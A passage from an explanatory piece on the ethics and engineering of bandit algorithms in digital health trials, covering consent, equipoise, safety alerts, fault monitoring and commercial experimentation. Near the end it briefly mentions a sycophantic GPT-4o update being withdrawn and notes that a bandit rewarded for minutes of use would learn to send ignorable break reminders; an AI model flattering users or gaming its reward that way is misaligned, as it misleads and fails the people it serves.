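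Kumar and colleagues then ran the system for eight weeks with 1,100 people recruited through the charity Mental Health America, choosing some messages with the bandit and others at random. Only 230 people rated any messages, and fewer than one message in ten got a rating.

| Message | Bandit: ratings | Bandit: average | Random: ratings | Random: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a link | 232 | 0.790 | 202 | 0.719 |
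| Without a link | 175 | 0.716 | 204 | 0.640 |

Overall, the bandit's messages had an average rating of 0.758 and the random ones 0.679. Messages with a link, the better kind, made up 57% of the bandit's rated messages and 50% of the random ones, which accounts for less than 0.006 of the 0.079 difference. The rest appears within each row, between messages of the same kind. Better matching of links to people's moods could have produced it, and so could chance or a difference in who replied. The random messages give clearer evidence on whether links help. Among them, links raised ratings by about 0.08, roughly two and a half standard errors, though the true uncertainty is larger because many ratings came from the same people.

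Adaptive choice can sometimes improve the evidence as well. To estimate several averages as precisely as possible overall, a researcher should give each arm a share of the tries proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, a rule that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. With two arms, if one has three times the standard deviation of the other, this cuts the total squared error by 20% compared with equal shares. Researchers don't know the standard deviations in advance, but Lin, Ham and Bojinov prove in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) that an algorithm can learn them from an initial phase of equal shares and still get a smaller error than with equal shares throughout, provided that the phase is long enough and the standard deviations differ enough.

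Health messages seldom meet the second condition. For yes-or-no rewards with success rates of 60% and 50%, the standard deviations are 0.49 and 0.50, and the possible saving is about 0.01%. An app with such arms has no statistical reason to adapt, so the only justification for adapting is the benefit to its participants.

Lin and colleagues propose three rules that trade estimation error against the reward lost during the experiment. Two mix an ordinary bandit, such as Thompson sampling, with some choices made purely for learning, with a short formula setting the proportions. The third recalculates the best allocation at almost every step. It generally performed best in simulations but needs far more computing. Under all three, the combined loss shrinks with the cube root of the number of choices, so halving it takes eight times as many choices.

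## Consent, safety and failures when the arms are tried on people

A bandit learns about a weaker arm only by giving it to people. Oralytics kept the probability of a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8, so this never stopped during the trial. A participant who clearly benefited from prompts would still go without one at about 28 of the 140 decision points. The limits help the later analysis, but they give that participant worse treatment.

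The ethical objection to this practice has five steps:

1. The algorithm's estimates favour one arm for this user at this moment.
2. It chooses a different arm anyway, in order to learn.
3. The user can therefore expect a worse result than the app could have given.
4. What the algorithm learns helps other users, or the same user later.
5. Nobody may give a person what seems worse for that person, for the sake of others, unless the person has agreed.

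If all five hold, exploring on people who have not agreed is wrong. Designers can reply that every arm is harmless, that nobody knows which arm is best, or that the users did agree.

### If every arm is harmless

When all the arms are harmless, the user loses little if the assistant tries one that looks worse. In the earlier example, a user accepted 6 of 10 breathing exercises and 2 of 4 walks, which gave estimated acceptance rates of 58% and 50%. Offering the walk instead of the breathing exercise lowers the estimated chance of acceptance by about 8 percentage points, and few people would say that this wrongs the user.

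An arm that is harmless for most people can hurt a particular person at a particular moment. One of LogMe's suggestions was to call a loved one, which would be cruel to a student whose mother had just died. Sending nothing is harmless only if the user does not need help. Designers therefore have to judge each arm in each situation, and they can't do this for situations the phone does not record.

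### If nobody knows which arm is best

Medical researchers justify randomised trials by equipoise, which means genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Sim, 2019) explains two versions. Charles Fried required each investigator to have no preference between the treatments. Benjamin Freedman later required only that the expert community had not settled the question.

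A bandit fits awkwardly with either version, because it starts to favour an arm long before the evidence would convince an expert. Hey (2019) argues in *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics* that while experts are unsure which treatment is better, no patient gains or loses by being in one group or another. Once experts know, the trial should drop the worse treatment. On this view, shifting the odds towards the leading arm does not benefit the people in the trial, and researchers should not claim that it does.

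Hey overlooks the value of weak evidence to someone who has to choose anyway. A user who could see the two acceptance records would sensibly pick the breathing exercise at 58% over the walk at 50%, even though no expert would call the question settled. But the same reasoning counts against exploration and in effect favours a greedy algorithm. Sim cites Richard Royall's point that a doctor who puts the patient first, and has enough evidence to favour treatment A, must give the next patient A with certainty, not just with high probability.

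The philosopher Alex London defends adaptive trials in another way. He argues that if each treatment still has some informed experts who would recommend it, giving a patient any of these treatments doesn't wrong the patient. Choosing among them by lottery doesn't either, whatever the odds.

This defence works well for health messages at the start, since no expert could say which of four exercise messages suits a given student. It gets weaker as the algorithm learns about the individual. For example, the eighth HeartSteps user kept getting suggestions even after the estimated benefit for that person had fallen below zero. Experts may still disagree about suggestions in general, but that is a poor reason to ignore this user's own record.

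### Who pays and who benefits

In many drug trials each patient is assigned a treatment once, so what researchers learn from that patient helps only others. Sim therefore concludes that adaptive trials rest on collective ethics, which weighs the total benefit, although supporters of these trials often appeal to individual ethics, which considers each patient separately.

A phone assistant is different because it makes many offers to the same person. If it learns separately for each user, the person who risks worse offers while it explores also benefits from what it learns, provided they stay long enough. But exploring helps very little within a few dozen offers, so someone who plans to use the app for a week has little reason to agree to it.

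Pooling breaks this link, because the first participants supply data that mainly help later ones. Sim considers whether people could choose when to join, but objects that somebody has to go first and that sicker patients can't safely wait. Christopher Palmer, a supporter of adaptive trials, replies that treating tomorrow's patients better than today's is what medical progress means. Sim answers that nobody decides when a patient falls ill, whereas researchers do decide how a trial treats its early participants. An app team could compensate them fairly cheaply by letting them keep the app after the trial, with everything it has learned.

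Hey and Kimmelman (2015), in *Are outcome-adaptive allocation trials ethical?*, start from equal groups as the default and most efficient design. Unequal groups usually need more people for the same precision, and Sim warns that more people in total may then receive the worse treatment.

The arithmetic supports this only in part. If both groups' results are equally variable, 100 people split equally give the same precision as 156 people split four to one. When most people in the larger trial get the better treatment, 31 get the worse one, compared with 50 in the equal split, so a lopsided split does not by itself harm more people. But if early results happen to favor the worse treatment and the algorithm assigns it four to one, 125 people get it. If this happened in one trial in five, an average of about 50 people per trial would get the worse treatment, the same as with an equal split.

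### Whether giving everyone the same thing is also an experiment

Designers who avoided exploration by offering every user the breathing exercise would also be imposing an option without consent, and nobody would have compared that option with the walk. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued on the website of Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2015) that running a comparison without consent is sometimes more ethical than following one's intuition and imposing one option on everyone.

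The education company Pearson randomly gave schools versions of its teaching software with different encouraging messages, or with none, and critics condemned it for experimenting on students. Students who got no encouragement attempted more problems than those who did. If Pearson had added encouragement for everyone, probably nobody would have objected, even though the software would have been worse.

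In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) ran 16 studies with 5,873 people to test whether people judge such cases inconsistently. In the first, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to prevent infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Each participant read one of three versions, in which the director printed the precautions on doctors' badges, put up posters, or assigned patients at random to one of these two methods. Average appropriateness ratings, from 1 to 5, were 3.93 for the badges, 4.35 for the posters and 2.74 for the experiment.

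The gap remained when the choice was between two approved blood pressure drugs labelled only A and B, so that participants had no reason to prefer either. It shrank by about 30% when patients in every version got whichever drug the first available doctor happened to prescribe. In the four studies whose written comments the researchers analysed, 18% of people who read about an experiment complained about missing consent or notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy for everyone made this complaint, although nobody had asked for consent there either.

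Researchers dispute whether people dislike experiments as such. In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) argue that people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike its worst option. Suppose half of the participants rate badges 5 and posters 3, and the other half do the reverse. Both options average 4, but every participant expects the experiment to give some patients an option they rate 3. They could therefore all rate the experiment 3 without disliking it more than its worst option. After correcting what they considered a statistical error, Dietvorst and colleagues found no aversion in the seven scenarios they tested, out of nine.

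Mazar and colleagues later concluded from seven replications that experiment aversion is neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, object that the one direct replication reproduced the original result perfectly.

The ethical point holds however people react, but it only justifies comparing two options when nobody knows which is better and either would be acceptable for everyone. A bandit may also keep offering an option after the evidence suggests it is worse, or try one that would be unacceptable to give to all users, and the ethical point doesn't justify either practice.

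Bird, Barocas and colleagues write in *Exploring or Exploiting?* that experiments run by autonomous systems carry risks of their own, and they question whether some common safeguards work against them. An A/B test usually has two versions, and a person can inspect both before it starts. A contextual bandit with 12 messages and 8 situations has 96 combinations to inspect. Without anyone deciding to, exploration will eventually send a message about the dangers of inactivity to a person who has just reported a terrible day, unless someone has ruled that combination out.

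### Agreeing to a policy that does not exist yet

Designers can tell a participant which arms a bandit may choose, but the probability of each will depend on results not yet collected. According to Sim, an informed participant would have to understand that the odds will shift during the trial, that they may still get the arm that looks worse, that the evidence behind a shift may turn out to be wrong, and that the earliest participants benefit least. Sim adds that evidence good enough to change the odds is good enough to share with participants, including those who have already joined.

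Taken literally, this would have required HeartSteps to send a notice every morning for 90 days, because its algorithm updated every night. The notices would also have spoiled the trial, because a user who reads that suggestions don't seem to help them may stop reading the suggestions, and the algorithm would then measure the effect of the notice.

It is more practical for consent to cover the procedure. Before joining, the user can learn:

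- what the arms are, including the option of getting nothing
- the lowest and highest probability of each arm, and the most messages the app may send in a day
- which data the algorithm uses, and whether other people's data affect the choices
- how to stop, and what happens to the data afterwards

With this information, a person can agree without knowing what the algorithm will learn. The designers must keep to the terms they described and ask again before changing them. If a language model writes the app's messages, the designers can't list every arm, so users can agree only to a description of what the model may write, which is a weaker form of consent.

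Consent also fails if the user misunderstands the purpose of the trial. Participants in medical trials often believe their doctors chose the treatment to suit their individual needs, a mistake called the therapeutic misconception. Meurer and colleagues suggested that adaptive trials reduce this mistake because they assign treatments in a way that is closer to what patients already believe. Sim thinks they make it worse, because a person who hears that the odds of getting each treatment depend on the results will assume the odds depend on their own results.

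A contextual bandit uses information about the individual, so a participant's belief that interventions are chosen for them is partly true and therefore harder to correct. The StayWell algorithm was meant to learn each person's preferences but chose each kind of tip almost equally often. A consent form that promised individually chosen tips would have misdescribed what participants received.

### Safeguards that the algorithm cannot override

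Since consent can't cover every message, much of the protection has to come from limits that hold whatever the algorithm learns. The simplest is to check the arms in advance. The StayWell team wrote 250 messages and kept 192 after four people reviewed them for clarity and for whether each fitted a single category of therapy technique. This review was mainly to keep the experiment clean. A safety check also involves considering how each message would read to someone who feels their worst.

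Limits on frequency protect users from an algorithm that malfunctions or learns the wrong thing. In Oralytics, staff checked every day how many prompts each participant was getting and were to call the engineers if the number was too high or too low. MiWaves automated the check, sending an email if, over seven days, a participant had received messages at more than 80% of decision points or at fewer than 20%.

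That alarm never went off, which is odd. Seven days contain 14 decision points, and if the app had sent messages by coin toss, a participant would have crossed one of the two limits in about 1.3% of weeks. Over four weeks with 122 participants, chance alone would have caused about six false alarms. Perhaps the team ran the check differently from its description, or perhaps it did not work, so the lack of alarms is reassuring only if someone tested the check.

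#### Human help

A route to human help should not be an arm. If "show the crisis line" were an arm with the probability limits Oralytics used for its prompts, the app would withhold the number from one in five people in crisis, however much it had learned. A bandit also can't distinguish a low reward caused by a crisis from any other low reward. In StayWell, a mood rating of 1 out of 9 only lowered the estimate for that day's kind of tip.

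StayWell ran its safety check outside the bandit algorithm. A program searched participants' replies for words such as "kill", "die", "suicide", "hurt" and "gun", and their Spanish equivalents. It emailed each match to the research team, who reviewed it within 24 hours. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues report 20 alerts, of which 19 were false. The false alerts included matches on "skills" (which contains "kill"), "San Diego" (which contains "die") and "my back hurts".

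In the one real case, an automated tip suggested that the participant remember a time when they had managed to improve their mood. The participant replied with a remark about dying to escape their misery. The lead researcher wrote to ask whether the participant was safe, and the participant said yes. The team then sent the numbers of a suicide hotline and a crisis text line, and explained that nobody regularly monitored the messages. The participant stayed in the study until the end without another alert. The tip would have passed almost any review, so checking messages in advance can't replace reading the replies.

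Nineteen false alarms are manageable in a trial. With 1,121 participants for about 58 days each, the team had one alert to check for every 3,250 days of participation. At the same rate, an assistant with a million daily users would produce about 300 alerts a day, nearly all of them false. Matching whole words would prevent the false alarms from "skills" and "San Diego" but would also miss "killing".

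The 20 alerts also can't show how many worrying replies contained none of the listed words. A review within 24 hours may come too late for someone in immediate danger, so an app for people with depression should also have a fixed rule for showing crisis contacts immediately.

### What went wrong in the field

Most of the known failures in these trials were ordinary software faults. In Oralytics, brushing data went from the toothbrush to the manufacturer's cloud, then to a central controller, then to the learning algorithm. The algorithm's choices went back through the controller to an app on the participant's phone. Different teams built these parts, and a fault in any part could leave participants without prompts or give the algorithm bad data.

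The team prepared three fallback procedures before the trial:

- If a phone can't get new instructions, it follows the last ones it received. To make this possible, the system drew up a schedule for the next 70 days every morning, not just for that day.
- If the system can't work out a schedule, it decides each prompt by coin toss.
- If data are missing or malformed, the system stores them but leaves them out of the algorithm's weekly update.

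All three came into use. The table follows Trella and colleagues' published list of faults, which misprints some of the 2023 dates as 2024.

| Date | Fault | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Could not read the database | 1 | Coin toss |
| 16–17 November 2023 | Whole service down | 23 | Last schedule on the phone |
| 17 November 2023 | Could not read the database | 1 | Coin toss |
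| 25–30 November 2023 | No data on app use | 1 | Data left out of update |
| 15–16 December 2023 | No data on app use | 1 | Data left out of update |
| 24–25 January 2024 | Whole service down | 24 | Last schedule on the phone |
| 21 February 2024 | Could not read the database | 5 | Coin toss |

The faults affected 109 of about 5,530 participant-days, or 2%. The two service-wide outages caused 94 of these, so the 70-day schedules were the most useful precaution. The coin toss also helps, because its probability is known and analysts can still use the data.

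However, the schedules use the participant's real context only for the current day. For the next two weeks they use the latest brushing average and assume that the participant has not opened the app, and after that they choose at random with even odds. A phone fetches a new schedule only when its owner opens the app, so someone who stopped opening it would get prompts at random after two weeks. Good choices probably matter most for that person.

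The fallbacks also could not prevent the worst loss, which happened when an engineering fault saved the data of 7 of the 79 participants incorrectly. The team could not use these data, so seven people joined a 70-day study without contributing to its results.

StayWell lost more participants. Because of a coding error, 97 people in the learning group did not receive the messages the algorithm was meant to choose, and the team removed them from the analysis. They were 7.6% of the 1,272 people enrolled.

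The removal also raises a question about the comparison between groups. Afterwards, the learning group had 378 people and the other two had 377 and 366. If all 97 people removed came from the learning group, it would have been about 100 people larger than the others before the removal, which balanced randomisation should not produce. The team may have enrolled replacements, but Arévalo Avalos and colleagues do not explain the numbers. Replacements who joined later might have differed from the people they replaced.

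### Red, yellow and green

Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, argue that the developers of a learning algorithm must protect participants and keep the data usable for science. They sort faults into three levels of severity so that engineers know what to fix first. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, describe how the scheme worked in Oralytics and MiWaves.

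| Level | Meaning | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Participants' experience or the scientific value of the data is at risk | Automatic email, immediate repair | The MiWaves server ran short of memory |
| Yellow | The algorithm can't learn or personalise properly | Automatic email, less urgent repair | The Oralytics algorithm lost contact with its database |
| Green | Analysts need to know what happened | Written record of the time, the cause, and the people and decision points affected | The MiWaves algorithm crashed during an update and used its old estimates for a day |

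A fallback turns some red faults into yellow ones, because the participant still gets something reasonable while the engineers work. The scheme can't prevent a fault that nobody foresaw. The MiWaves team added the memory check only after two incidents in which low memory brought down the algorithm and its database. The check gave one warning later in the trial, and the team increased the memory.

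Some of the classifications look too mild. On the first day of MiWaves, the staff removed participants they had found to be fraudulent without updating the algorithm's list, so some people received the choice meant for someone else. The team fixed this within a day and classed it as yellow. The error did little harm with messages about cannabis, but the same error with drug doses could kill someone.

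In Oralytics, the controller once stopped waiting before the algorithm had finished and sent some participants blank schedules. Staff noticed that only a few people had any prompts planned, and engineers fixed the fault on the next business day. The team rated the fault's severity green because the algorithm had worked. Severity should instead depend on the effect on participants, who miss their prompts whichever program fails.

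### Why a trial can't simply improve its algorithm

A registered trial tests a particular intervention, and the algorithm is part of it, so a team that notices a weakness cannot simply change the algorithm as the developers of a commercial app would. Trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health must register their design in advance. Trella and colleagues argue that unplanned changes would leave other scientists unsure what the team had tested and unable to repeat it. Several of the analyses in the previous section also depend on knowing exactly how the algorithm made its choices, which is much harder if the rules changed partway through. A fallback avoids the problem because the team writes it into the design beforehand.

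Repairing a fault is different from changing the design. During MiWaves, engineers restarted programs, added memory and corrected the list of participants, which restored the planned system. They chose not to immediately repair a fault that lost data when a participant travelled to another time zone and missed a check-in. The fault affected fewer than 3% of decision points, which the algorithm left out of its updates.

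Under this rule, if the designers chose a poor formula and the algorithm keeps sending useless prompts, participants will receive them until the trial ends or someone stops it. This is a strong reason to test the algorithm on simulated users and in a small pilot first, as the Oralytics team did.

### A registered trial and a commercial assistant

A company can run the same algorithm on far more people under far looser rules. The table shows the usual differences.

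| | StayWell and Oralytics | Typical commercial app |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | A university board approved the plan | Rarely any |
| Consent | Participants agreed to the study before it began | General terms of use |
| Public record | Registered trial | Whatever the company publishes |
| Stopping | Participants could leave the study | Users can delete the app or switch off notifications |
| Changing the algorithm | Only as planned | At any time |

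According to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, social media platforms don't ask users for consent to A/B tests, and users rarely know about them. The risk is usually minimal, since most tests compare wordings or formats. For sensitive topics, or for messages that might deceive or manipulate, the overview advises researchers to use their own platform, where they can ask for consent or explain the experiment afterwards.

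University researchers can also work under the looser rules. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads* used Meta's testing tool to compare Covid-19 vaccination advertisements in six countries. The ethics board at the University of Texas at Austin ruled the study exempt, and the team did not seek consent, because Meta handled all contact with users and gave the researchers only totals. Meyer and colleagues point out that US rules often treat a hospital's test of safety reminders as "quality improvement", which needs neither ethics review nor consent. A person's protection can therefore depend more on how an institution classifies the experiment than on what happens to that person.

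Stopping is also easier in a trial. In StayWell, 54 people left by texting STOP, after 17 days on average. Users of a commercial app can often opt out of exploration only by giving up the app. It would be better to let them keep the app and switch off exploration, so that they always got the arm with the best estimate. They would still benefit from what the algorithm learned from others, but the burden of exploration would fall on fewer people.

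The one real advantage of commercial freedom is speed. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update after three days, whereas a registered trial might have had to keep using it until the end.

General-purpose assistants now also interrupt their users to help them. In August 2025, OpenAI began to suggest breaks during long ChatGPT sessions and said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear. ChatGPT also directs people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis lines. A California law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to send a break reminder at least every three hours to users they know are minors, and to have a procedure for referring people at risk of suicide to crisis services.

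There appears to be no public account of a company using a bandit to choose break reminders or crisis messages. Crisis help should follow a fixed rule in any case. A bandit could choose the timing and wording of break reminders, but if it were rewarded for minutes of use, it would learn to send the reminder that people are most likely to ignore.
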